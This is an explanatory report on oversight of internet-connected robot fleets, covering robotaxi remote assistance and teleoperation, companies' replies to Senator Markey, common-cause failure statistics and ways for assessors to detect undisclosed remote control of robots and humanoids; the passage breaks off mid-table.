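# Safety, Oversight and Liability for Internet-Connected Robot Fleets

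## What a connected robot fleet is and who can command it

A *robot fleet* is a group of robots that one organisation runs through shared software, servers and staff. The robots may be driverless taxis, delivery carts, lawn mowers, vacuum cleaners or humanoids, and the organisation does not have to own them. A mower in a private garden belongs to a fleet if its manufacturer can send it instructions and new software over the internet. The connection lets a small staff look after many machines, but it also means one fault or stolen password can affect all of them.

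The best public counts of fleet size are for robotaxis. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. More than 1,200 of its cars were in San Francisco by September, according to a Bloomberg breakdown that Herger (2026) relays in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In China, Pony.ai had more than 1,700 robotaxis in late May 2026 and WeRide had about 1,000 at the end of April, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026).

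The delivery company Serve Robotics, which Uber spun off in 2021, has more than 2,000 pavement robots in the United States. That number comes from DoNews' *Serve Robotics与Grubhub合作启动三城机器人配送* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, so it is less reliable than the robotaxi counts. For yard robots, home robots and humanoids, the number of machines currently connected to the maker's servers is more useful than sales or production totals, which include machines that are broken, offline or still in a warehouse. Anyone who has to insure or approve such a fleet should ask the maker how many machines are connected.

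### One instruction, layer by layer

A robot's *control stack* is all the people and software, on the robot or far away, that can influence how it moves. Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped behind a van unloading in its lane, and a person in an office two states away instructs the taxi to go around. The instruction has to pass through most of the stack before the taxi moves.

At the bottom are the motor controllers, small computers that turn a target speed or steering angle into current for a motor or pressure on a brake. They typically correct their output hundreds or thousands of times a second, far too fast for any person to take part. Beside them a well-built robot has *interlocks*: safety mechanisms on the robot that block dangerous motion whatever command arrives. The switch that stops a mower's blade when someone lifts the mower is an interlock. Because it does not depend on where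 a command came from, it works equally well against a software fault, a tired remote worker and an intruder. (It loses that advantage if a remote update can switch it off.)

The *autonomy software* chooses the robot's movements. On road vehicles, engineers call it the automated driving system. It uses cameras and other sensors to revise its plan many times a second. It must also handle emergency braking, because nobody further away can react in time. In the example, the software has found no path past the van that it rates as acceptable, so it requests help.

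That request goes to the fleet server, the company computers that assign trips, send out maps and connect robots with staff. An instruction from the server can reach one car in seconds and the whole fleet in not much longer. Company dispatchers can send instructions through the server, and public officials can do so indirectly. Under the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles adopted that April, emergency officials can send a company a message that marks out an area. The company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

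In *remote assistance*, a distant person answers questions or suggests a path, while the autonomy software still drives the vehicle or moves the robot. The fullest descriptions of this work are in letters that seven self-driving companies wrote in early 2026 to US Senator Edward Markey, a critic of the industry. The published set opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, written on behalf of the truck company Aurora, and includes letters from Waymo and Tesla. The letters are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders have checked little of them, although Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme in 2025.

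Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, describes in the Waymo letter how the company handles a car's request for help. The system matches the request with an available agent certified for that kind of question. The agent looks at the scene and might suggest a path around the van. The car's software then compares the path with what the sensors currently detect, and follows it, delays it or rejects it. In Waymo's example, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The median signal delay is about 150 milliseconds each way for the American offices and 250 for those abroad, while the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", so nearly all of the time is spent on a person looking, thinking and answering.

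At 30 miles per hour a car covers about 13 metres every second, so remote assistance cannot prevent a collision, and McNamara writes that Waymo does not intend it to. He adds that the software resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent has answered. Remote assistance takes up little time, but a wrong answer can still put a car where it should not be. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote worker supplied incorrect information that the software could have rejected but did not.

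Interiano explains that, under Aurora's safety requirements, a truck that gets no answer should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. The aim is to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the stable, stopped state a robot should be in when it cannot safely continue.

*Remote driving* differs in that a distant person directly controls the motion. For robots other than vehicles, this is usually called *teleoperation*. Tesla allows it as a last resort. Karen Steakley, who signed the Tesla letter, writes that remote staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Elsewhere in the letter, she writes that direct control can begin only when the car is stopped. Without driving the car directly, staff can nudge it forwards or backwards, change its destination, lock or unlock its doors and reboot its systems.

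Delay matters much more here, because the driver must continuously receive video and send commands back. Motional, another robotaxi developer, does not allow remote driving, but it told Senator Markey's office that its delays were 300 milliseconds from the car to the company's office and 80 milliseconds back. At 10 miles per hour, a car would travel about 1.7 metres in that combined time, not counting the driver's reaction time.

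The boundary between assistance and driving is less clear than the companies' letters suggest. Waymo writes that it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, to clear a fast lane. The tool has so far been used only in training. Using it may count as remote driving in California, which defines a remote driver as anyone who performs even part of the driving task in real time, including steering and acceleration. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department took this definition, and the one for remote assistants, from the industry's own standard. An assessor should therefore give more weight to how a remote worker's controls affect the car's motion than to what the company calls the job.

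The last layer is the manufacturer's maintenance and update access. An engineer with this access usually works over hours or days and may never see a particular robot on a screen. But an update can replace the autonomy software, change a speed limit, or let remote staff do more, and it affects every robot that installs it. For robots in homes and yards, this may be the most powerful human role, and the owner may not know who holds it.

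A *command path* is the chain of servers, networks and credentials through which an outside instruction reaches a robot. Anyone who controls a link in that chain may be able to send commands without holding any of the jobs described above, and outsiders have already hijacked robot mowers. An *undisclosed layer* is a part of the control stack that can affect motion and that the developer has not revealed to the assessor, user or regulator. An example would be a remote driving tool that a company leaves out of its permit application.

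### Level 2, Level 4 and the conditions attached

SAE International, an engineering society, grades the automation of road vehicles from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible for the driving. At Level 4, the software performs the entire driving task and reaches a minimal risk condition without human help, but only within set limits. These limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the *approved operating conditions*. They specify the places, speeds, weather and situations in which a robot has permission to work.

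The California DMV counts only Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving, which excludes systems that need a person's constant control or monitoring. A product's name does not determine whether it qualifies. Senator Markey's office points out that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" requires constant human supervision, which makes it Level 2 in the sense used here.

A Level 4 taxi can call on remote assistance many times a day and keep its grade, because the grade depends on who performs the driving task and who handles a failure. All seven companies declined to tell the senator how often their vehicles call for assistance. The SAE levels do not apply to mowers, pavement delivery carts or humanoids, so a maker who advertises a "Level 4" home robot is using the term outside the SAE standard.

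A regulator can also adjust the approved operating conditions. The California department can now restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather it can drive when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. To get a permit, a company has to describe its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because the argument is tied to that use, one that covers fifty cars in dry weather does not automatically cover a thousand, even if every car is identical.

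### From one robot to a thousand

Much of the difficulty comes from the cars being identical. A thousand robots running the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. If they share a command path, an expired certificate or a failed server can cut them all off together. They also share a small pool of remote agents. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any one time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars, according to McNamara's letter. Spreading those agents over four sites protects against the loss of one site, but it doesn't provide more agents when a large part of the fleet requests help within a few minutes, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

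A *common-cause failure* is one fault or event that disables or misleads many robots at the same time. It needs separate treatment because an average failure rate doesn't show how many robots can fail at once. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one robot stops per day. If the only possible fault is a shared one with the same daily chance, the average is still one per day, but all 1,000 robots stop together on one day in 1,000 and none stop on the other days.

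Shared failures leave that average unchanged but widen the spread around it. For *N* robots and a daily chance *p*, the variance of the number that stop is *Np*(1 − *p*) when failures are independent and *N*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is *N* times larger, when they are fully shared. Real fleets lie between the two. The middle column of figures below assumes that nine-tenths of each robot's risk comes from independent faults and one-tenth from a fault that stops the whole fleet.

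| For 1,000 robots on a given day | All risk independent | One-tenth of risk shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number that stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 10 | 32 |
| Chance that none stop | 37% | 41% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more stop | about 1 in 9 million | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The fleet in the middle column is the most worrying. On an ordinary day it is almost impossible to distinguish from the independent fleet, but it is about 900 times as likely to have a day when ten or more robots stop, and on such a day a thousand will stop. A fault can also be serious without reaching the whole fleet. Caixin reported that nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled together in Wuhan on 31 March 2026.

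Shared failures also take much longer to clear. Suppose the operator has ten crews, and each needs half an hour to reach and move a stopped robot. If robots fail independently, one crew is usually enough, and five or more robots will stop on the same day only about once in nine months. After a shared failure, the ten crews clear 20 robots an hour and need 50 hours to finish. During that time, the remaining robots may block junctions, ambulances and one another.

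In a year-long trial, a fleet whose whole risk is shared has a 69% chance of having no stops (0.999^365), while the independent fleet would have about 365. Someone who compared the two by counting incidents would most likely make the mistake of approving the fleet with shared risk.

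## Finding out what controls the robot when the developer does not say

An assessor usually has to start from the developer's own description of its robots, which may be incomplete. Some developers advertise autonomy without disclosing that remote staff do part of the robots' work. Others do not disclose software or vendor access. An owner may believe that nobody else can command the robot when its maker also can, as with the maintenance backdoor in Yarbo's robot mowers.

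Hidden remote staff make a robot look more capable than it is and leave the fleet dependent on a support centre that the buyer has not examined. Hidden vendor access lets strangers control a robot's blades or arms in a private home. It is also harder to find, because an assessor can look for the shifts, wages and live video that remote staff need, but a dormant maintenance login may leave no trace until someone uses it.

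Ordinary software can also control part of a robot that is said to be under user control. When a person pilots a humanoid through a headset, balance software places its feet and may also smooth or block arm movements. If the robot then hits someone, the owner's control is only part of the explanation.

### An assessor's procedure

The first task is to list every channel that can move the robot. Starting with the hardware helps, because every outside instruction has to enter through a radio, port, button, microphone or camera. For example, an assessor can identify six channels for Neo, a $20,000 home humanoid from the company 1X, by reading its product page, *NEO*, before asking any questions. The page says Neo has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. Owners can speak to it, set chores in a phone app, or pilot it from anywhere with the app and a virtual-reality headset. A 1X employee can guide it at scheduled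 times, and its autonomy software controls it otherwise. 1X also promises that Neo will gain new abilities, so the company presumably has a way to send it new software.

For each channel, the assessor asks who may use it, under what conditions, at what speed and with what priority. Priority determines which instruction the robot follows when two conflict. If a remote employee is moving Neo's arm and the owner tells it to stop, the robot should obey the owner, and the assessor should watch it do so. 1X lists a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second, about 14 miles per hour, and a hand speed of 8 metres per second, but gives no lower maximum for remote sessions. The assessor should also ask which channels can change the limits on the others, because a speed cap offers little protection if a remote update can raise it.

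The assessor should examine the logs next, choosing the dates and robots rather than letting the developer choose them. Every entry should include the software version. The assessor then uses external tests to check the logs, which may reveal channels that are not logged.

The assessor records every refusal in the file as a gap in the evidence, with the exact question, the developer's reason and the assumption used in place of an answer. A refusal doesn't prove that the developer has something to hide, but if the file omits the question, a later reader may assume that the answer was reassuring. The substitute assumption should be the least favourable one that the other evidence allows. If a company will not say how fast its staff can drive a delivery robot, the assessor assumes they can drive it at its top speed. The company can correct that assumption at any time by answering.

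### What seven companies told Senator Markey

The largest public attempt to get such answers is Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry of February 2026. He sent 14 questions to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. One question was how often remote sessions take place, per mile or per trip, and what share of them changes the vehicle's driving plan. No company gave a rate. His office sent follow-up inquiries and received more figures on signal delay, but still no rate.

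The companies disclosed more about what their remote staff may do. The table summarises the letters in the set that begins with Interiano's reply for Aurora.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Reply on frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | "Varies"; offers a private briefing |
| May Mobility | Suggest a choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour | Confidential, fast-changing and not comparable between companies |
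| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, or direct the vehicle to move or stop | No rate, but gives the share of one type of request |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No rate; cites security, privacy and proprietary information |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or destination, nudge the car; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Skips the question; cites trade secrets |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a tool not yet used outside training can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | Confidential; the raw number is "not material" |
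| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Does not address it |

Some of this authority goes further than "advice" implies. When a May Mobility agent approves a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, the agent lifts a restriction that the software would otherwise have kept. The software still carries out the manoeuvre, but it might not have done so without the approval. An assessor should therefore ask what the vehicle would have done if the agent had not answered.

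Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets staff drive a car directly in service. Markey's office writes that every company promised its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Tesla letter contains no such promise for direct control. Steakley writes that direct control must begin with the car at a standstill, that the connection and the car's systems must be in order, and that speed and acceleration are limited. She does not say that the car will brake automatically if a remote driver steers it towards a person. An assessor could find out in an afternoon by testing the car with a dummy on a closed track.

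According to McNamara, Waymo confirms in every software release that the car still rejects unsafe path suggestions. If so, Waymo already has test results that an assessor can request. It is plausible that the car rejects advice that conflicts with something its sensors have clearly detected, such as the cyclist in Waymo's example. The claim is less convincing when the software has misinterpreted the scene, because it may evaluate the answer using the same misinterpretation that led it to request help. The school bus case, in which a Waymo car followed a remote worker's wrong information, shows that the check can fail. A good test would give the software deliberately wrong suggestions in simulation and on a closed course, and report separately how many it rejected because of an obstacle and how many because of a traffic rule.

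### Do the reasons for withholding the rate hold up?

The companies objected to publishing the data, but none said it lacked them. All seven keep logs of remote sessions, and Waymo's letter mentions internal figures on how often requests occur, broken down by city and time of day.

The best of these reasons is competition. An intervention rate for each software version would show rivals how quickly a company's software is improving, and McNamara argues that this would cause Waymo unfair harm. That may well be true, but it only justifies keeping the rate from rivals, not from a regulator or an auditor bound to secrecy. McNamara's own complaint is about a letter that someone might publish "without legal assurance of proper protections". Waymo is also inconsistent about what is secret. The letter lists the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but it gives the number of agents on duty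 and the size of the fleet.

May Mobility objects that the rate changes constantly and that companies measure it differently. Both points are fair, but companies could easily address them by stating the software version and defining their terms. Waymo calls the raw number of requests immaterial because the software usually resolves the problem before an agent answers. This is partly right, since frequent requests that rarely need an answer may simply reflect cautious software. The senator also asked what share of sessions changed the driving plan, which would have distinguished cautious requests from necessary ones, but Waymo withheld that figure too.

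The security objection is weaker. Knowing that a car sends two help requests an hour doesn't make it easier to break into. It might help someone overload the support centre, because the request rate and the number of agents together roughly indicate spare capacity. But a three-month average, published some months late, would reveal little about spare capacity on a particular evening.

Motional came closest to giving a figure. It wrote in its letter that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now, and it attributes the drop to better lane changes and avoidance. These shares show what kind of help the cars need, but not whether they need less of it. Suppose Motional began with 100 interactions a day, 90 of them about static obstacles. If the other ten stayed constant, a 6% share means the total fell to about 11. If the 90 stayed constant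 and the other interactions increased, the same share means the total rose to 1,500.

### What staffing numbers can establish

When a company withholds the rate of help requests, its staffing still limits how much help it can give. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. In one hour, they work a total of 70 × 3,600 = 252,000 seconds, or 84 seconds per car. If an average request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, they can handle at most 84 ÷ 30 = 2.8 requests per vehicle-hour.

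In general, the ceiling is 3,600*Ak* ÷ (*Vft*), where *A* is the number of agents, *k* the number of requests each can handle at once, *V* the number of vehicles, *f* the fraction of them in use and *t* the seconds per request. Waymo has published approximate values for only *A* and *V*. The other three make a large difference:

| Most requests per active vehicle-hour | All 3,000 cars active | Half active | Half active, two requests at once |
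|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds per request | 8.4 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| 60 seconds | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 120 seconds | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

These figures are ceilings because they assume that every agent is busy every second. Agents sometimes wait for work, and a centre at full occupancy would have an ever-growing queue. Some of Waymo's agents also deal with collisions, police and towing, which can take far longer than 30 seconds. But McNamara writes that a typical interaction lasts only seconds, so 30 may be too high for routine questions. The ceiling also applies only to requests that take up an agent's time, and cars could send many more that the software resolves first.

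Doing the calculation per trip or per mile avoids the question of how many cars are active. Waymo reported about 400,000 paid trips and 4 million driverless miles a week. If each request takes 30 seconds and each agent handles one at a time, 70 agents on duty around the clock could handle at most 1.4 million requests a week. That is 3.5 per trip, or one every 2.8 miles.

The staffing would fit a fleet that needs help every few miles or one that needs it once a month, so 2.8 can't be read as Waymo's intervention rate. But the numbers rule out the strongest suspicion about robotaxis, that people secretly drive them all the time. If each of the 70 agents drove one car, they could drive less than 5% of a fleet with 1,500 cars on the road. This relies on Waymo's own count, so an assessor should check it against shift rosters and ask whether staff with other job titles can affect how a car moves.

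### What humanoid makers admit and what observers infer

The assessor can't get the same reassurance from staffing for humanoids, because one operator can control one robot for a whole chore. The assessor has to rely more on what makers admit, and should keep those admissions separate from what observers have concluded by watching.

1X acknowledges that it uses teleoperation. In its Expert Mode, the owner picks a chore and a time in the app, and an employee connects at that time and does the chore through the robot, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. Each session also supplies training data for the autonomy software. Chief executive Bernt Børnich has acknowledged that remote operators will do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Early buyers must agree to let staff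 see into their homes, but they decide when an operator may connect and can mark areas off limits and have people blurred in the video. A ring of light on the robot's head shows that a session is active.

Journalists' experience fits this. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with Neo in 2025 and watched it put forks in a dishwasher, wipe a table and fold a sweater, all under the control of an operator in a headset. Fortune (2025), reporting on the same test, also counted no autonomous tasks. Компьютерра reports that when the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork tried the robot, it lost its balance and couldn't pick up an object from the floor, and a person had to finish the tasks.

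Those tests are all about a year old. 1X has since announced a "world model", software that predicts how a scene will change, and claims in a press release that the model can turn any prompt into fully autonomous action. It also updated Neo's hands in July 2026 and showed them changing light bulbs and picking grapes. But engineers had preprogrammed parts of that demonstration or controlled them live, according to a WIRED interview cited in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026). The new software may work well, but an edited video that mixes three kinds of control is weak evidence for it.

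1X's wording also understates what its staff do. The product page promises that Neo "works autonomously by default" and describes the expert as guiding the robot or supervising its actions, but a person who moves a robot's arms through a headset is teleoperating it. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025), Steve Crowe, who edits a robotics trade magazine, urges 1X to embrace teleoperation as a business and as a route to autonomy. He points to a major gap between the promised robot and the existing one, and proposes selling Neo as a body for remote cleaners. He adds that 1X would have to be open about when a person is in control.

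1X has not specified which of Neo's functions will be fully autonomous, according to OODA Loop, and the company's product page gives no figure for how much of Neo's working time an employee controls. Evidence from customers' homes would help, but it is unclear whether any customers have robots yet. Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile for investors, reports that initial consumer deployments have started. But on 3 November 2026, Koetsier (2026) called Neo "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, and Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X planned to make its first private deliveries by the end of that year. These reports may conflict because 1X's own home-testing programme receives robots before customers do.

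The number of operators would be a useful substitute for the missing figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that 1X is aiming for 10,000 robots in its factory's first year. Giving each robot one hour of Expert Mode a day would take more than 1,400 operators working seven-hour shifts. If 1X employed 100 operators, the average robot could get only about four minutes of remote control a day, and most of its other work would have to be autonomous or left undone.

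For Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, the evidence is more indirect. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says only that Optimus was "seemingly" under remote control, an inference from how the robot behaved. There is better evidence that Tesla has the means to control its robots remotely. DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026) describes Tesla staff teleoperating robots in seven-hour shifts with motion-capture suits and headsets. It summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation of 23 February 2026 into the human labour behind humanoids, though it mislabels the magazine's journalism as academic. But companies also use teleoperation to collect training data, so having such a team doesn't establish who was controlling a particular robot at a particular show. Only a session log for that robot, or a witness in the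 control room, could settle that. Customers can't buy an Optimus and test it either, because Tesla now aims to begin deliveries in late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a first-hand account of other demonstrations, describes operators who worked behind the stage so that the performance looked autonomous. At a robot race in the same venue, four engineers accompanied one humanoid around an obstacle course. Two held a frame to catch it if it fell, and two steered it by keyboard and remote control.

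Makers often post robot videos without stating whether the robot was acting by itself or a person was steering it. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from the small outlet Token Runner, checked ten videos from six humanoid makers on 28 October 2026 for any statement that the robot was acting by itself. Three videos, all from Figure, had one. Another was partly labelled, five had no statement, and one 1X video went unchecked because it had no captions. None stated when a person was steering. The sample is small, and the outlet notes that a label records what the maker claims, not what the robot did. An assessor should not treat an unlabelled video as evidence of autonomy, and should test the claim in a labelled one. According to BGR, Unitree, whose video had no label, tells customers that most tasks will need teleoperation for training.

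### External tests, logs and full inspection

An assessor who has only the robot can do *black-box testing*, which means changing its surroundings or its connection and watching the result. The simplest test is to cut the connection. If the robot still completes a chore, the chore didn't need a remote person, but if it fails, it may have been relying on either a person or software in a data centre. Unplugging the home router will not isolate Neo, which has its own 5G link, so the test needs a shielded room.

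Adding delay to the connection can show whether the robot is controlled remotely. Suppose a robot takes 0.6 seconds to react when someone moves the cup it is reaching for, and the assessor then adds 0.3 seconds of delay in each direction. If the reaction still takes 0.6 seconds, software on the robot is controlling the hand. If it takes 1.2 seconds, the video is going out and a command is coming back before the hand moves. This test works even when the developer encrypts all the traffic, but it can't distinguish a person from remote software.

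To tell whether a data centre or human operators control the robots, the assessor can start the same chore on many robots at once. A data centre will probably cope with 20 requests, but a team of five operators can start only five, and the other robots will have to wait. The developer should not know the test date in advance, since it could bring in extra operators.

Black-box tests are poor at showing that something never happens. If a robot completes 100 chores without remote help, the true share that needs it could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence (0.97^100 is about 0.05). A maintenance login that nobody used during the test will not appear in the results.

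*Log access* can show how often people intervened, for how long and under which software version, which outside tests can't. But a log contains only what someone programmed the system to record, so an assessor should compare records from different systems. At Aurora, according to Interiano, recording begins when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool, and the system links the session to that person's user identity. Those sessions should match the shift roster and the instructions that the trucks recorded receiving. An instruction in a truck's log that matches no session suggests that the truck can receive instructions through another channel. What the company doesn't keep also matters. May Mobility records its agents' screens but doesn't keep the raw data stream after a session ends, so the screen recording may be the only evidence of what an agent saw.

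*Full inspection* adds the source code, the settings, the list of credentials and interviews with staff. It is the only one of the three with a good chance of finding a dormant channel. It can also establish that the software contains no remote driving function, which would be much stronger evidence than a log that records no remote driving. But the finding applies only to the version inspected, and the next update may make it out of date. The assessor has to confirm that the robots run that version, for example by comparing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Inspecting the code also can't show how often staff use a function, so the assessor still needs the logs.

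TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's remote assistance falls between log access and full inspection. According to the Waymo letter, the auditors visited the site for several days and checked whether the work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. The audit confirmed that Waymo followed an industry consortium's best practice. This is better evidence than a company's word, but the audit assessed conformity and gave the public no intervention rate.

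It does show that a company will open its remote operations to an outsider who keeps its secrets. Several of the seven companies offered the senator something similar. Aurora proposed a briefing that would protect its proprietary information, and Tesla was willing to discuss "alternative means". A briefing alone would not be enough, because the company decides what to show. A better arrangement would let an independent auditor query the logs on the company's premises, under a confidentiality agreement, and take away only the agreed results. The regulator could receive exact rates, and the public would get a range six months later, such as "between 0.1 and 0.5 interventions per hour".

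To expose later edits, the company could give the regulator a hash of each day's log at midnight. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but if the company changed an entry, the log would no longer match it. An incomplete log would still produce a valid hash, so the comparison with rosters and robot records is still necessary.

### A minimum disclosure sheet

Much of the argument over the senator's question came from undefined terms, so a standard sheet should define them. Here an *intervention* is any human answer or command that changes what the robot does or allows it to do something it otherwise would not. Requests that the software resolved before a human responded are not interventions, and the sheet counts them separately.

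| Entry | What the developer reports for each software version |
|---|---|
| Use | Robot model, dates, places, number of robots and hours in active use |
| Requests | How many the robots sent, and how many a person answered |
| Interventions | Number per active robot-hour, by type: approved a plan, suggested a path, ordered a stop or short move, controlled motion directly |
| Rejections | How many human suggestions the software refused |
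| Direct control | Sessions, total minutes, highest speed reached and the speed limit that the robot enforces |
| Staff | People on duty at the busiest and quietest hours, seconds per request, and the most robots one person may handle at once |
| Failures | Times a robot gave up on a task or needed someone to come to it |
| Vendor access | Every update or maintenance channel that can affect motion, who holds it and how often they used it |
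| Gaps | Each question the developer declined to answer, and why |

Each software version needs its own row, because a fleet average can hide a bad release. Suppose an older version ran for 90,000 hours with 45,000 interventions, or 0.5 per hour, while a new one ran for 10,000 hours with 15,000 interventions, or 1.5 per hour. The fleet average is 0.6, only slightly above the old rate, but the new version requires three times as many interventions per hour. Once every robot has installed it, the support centre will have three times as much work as it did with the old version.

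The developer should count hours only while a robot is performing or attempting a task. Otherwise, idle robots, such as mowers stored in garages, would make the rate look better than it is. For road vehicles, the developer should also report interventions per mile, which is harder to distort by leaving cars parked.

The row on failures is there because a low intervention rate can be a bad sign. A developer could halve the rate by setting its robots to request help half as often, but some would then stand still in the road or leave chores unfinished. If interventions fall while failures rise, the robots have not become more autonomous.

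## Setting limits on remote guidance and remote driving

Once an assessor knows which channels can move a robot, someone has to decide how much control each channel may give a remote operator. The operator can answer a question, draw a path, move the robot slowly or drive it. The more of the movement the operator controls, the fewer chances the robot has to catch a mistake.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) separates remote assistance from remote driving by who plans the movement and who carries it out, so the equipment on the person's desk doesn't determine which one is happening. If a car draws a proposed path over the camera picture and a person steers along it by hand, the person is driving, even though the car helped with the planning.

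### From answering a question to driving

A person who answers a robot's request for guidance sees camera images and a prompt. Motional's agents, for example, get feeds from the outside cameras and sensors but no video or audio from the cabin. The robot can do little to check the answer before acting on it, because the request concerns something its own software could not determine with confidence. It can therefore plan its actions as if a wrong answer were true.

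When the person draws a path, the robot has more to check, because it can compare the path with the obstacles it detects, the edge of the road and the traffic rules in its map. Zoox's staff see what the car sees and hears and what it plans to do, according to the company's letter in the set that opens with Interiano's, so they may notice where the software has gone wrong. Errors still get through when a hazard doesn't look like an obstacle. For example, a path across wet concrete may look clear to the sensors.

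Slow remote driving is for a robot stuck somewhere dangerous. The operator needs a live view of the ground on every side, and the robot should limit the speed, steering angle and distance per command. Even with these safeguards, the operator is most likely to miss low or hidden objects. In May 2026, a remote Tesla operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road in Houston drove it onto a grassy slope and into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). The crash damaged property but injured nobody.

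A remote driver has to judge everything by eye from continuous video. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) proposes that operators give a vehicle commands instead of steering it. It explains that remote drivers have great difficulty judging speed, acceleration and slope, and cannot feel the pedals respond. The robot can still brake for obstacles if the developer leaves that function on and the remote driver can't override it. There should also be a rule for ending a session. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described an operator who guides the vehicle back to a safe state, asks it to resume driving, and then watches until both have disconnected.

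Tesla's two earlier crashes under remote control happened at higher speeds. Electrek reports that in July 2025 an operator took over a car that would not move, accelerated, turned left and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remotely driven car hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* confirms that both cars had a safety monitor aboard, but the monitors did not prevent the collisions.

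By late November the total had reached five, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). This is an individual analyst's count from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. In two of the five, Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the form's driver field and mentioned one only in the written narrative, so a search by that field alone will miss both.

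We can't calculate a crash rate from the five crashes because Tesla has not disclosed how many remote sessions ended without one. Crash reports cover only collisions, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't help estimate the rate. Motorhead found no remote driver in control in more than 2,700 Waymo and Zoox reports, as expected from companies whose staff don't drive the cars remotely. The crashes suggest that Tesla's 10 mph cap limits the damage but doesn't prevent collisions. A car's sensors should also detect a fence or a barricade, so whatever automatic braking was active in those sessions was not enough.

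### How far a robot travels before a correction arrives

The seven companies described their signal delay to Senator Markey in ways that are hard to compare. The table combines their letters with the follow-up answers that his office published.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No answer | No answer |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, one-way | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back (380 ms round trip) | No figure published |
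| Nuro | 200 ms, one-way | No figure published |
| Tesla | No answer | No answer |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (one-way medians) | No figure published |
| Zoox | No figure published | 333 ms |

One-way latency measures only part of the delay. Waymo's 250 milliseconds is lower than Motional's 300, but if Waymo's return signal takes as long, its overseas round trip is about 500 milliseconds, compared with Motional's 380. The lack of a latency figure from Tesla matters most because its staff are the only ones who drive vehicles remotely.

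The distance a robot covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. During Motional's 0.38-second round trip, a car covers 1.7 metres at 10 mph and 5.1 metres at 30 mph. The remote driver also has to notice the hazard and react, and the car then has to brake. The next table assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Delay (0.38 s) | Reaction (1.5 s) | Braking | Total |
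|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 1.3 m | 0.1 m | 1.7 m |
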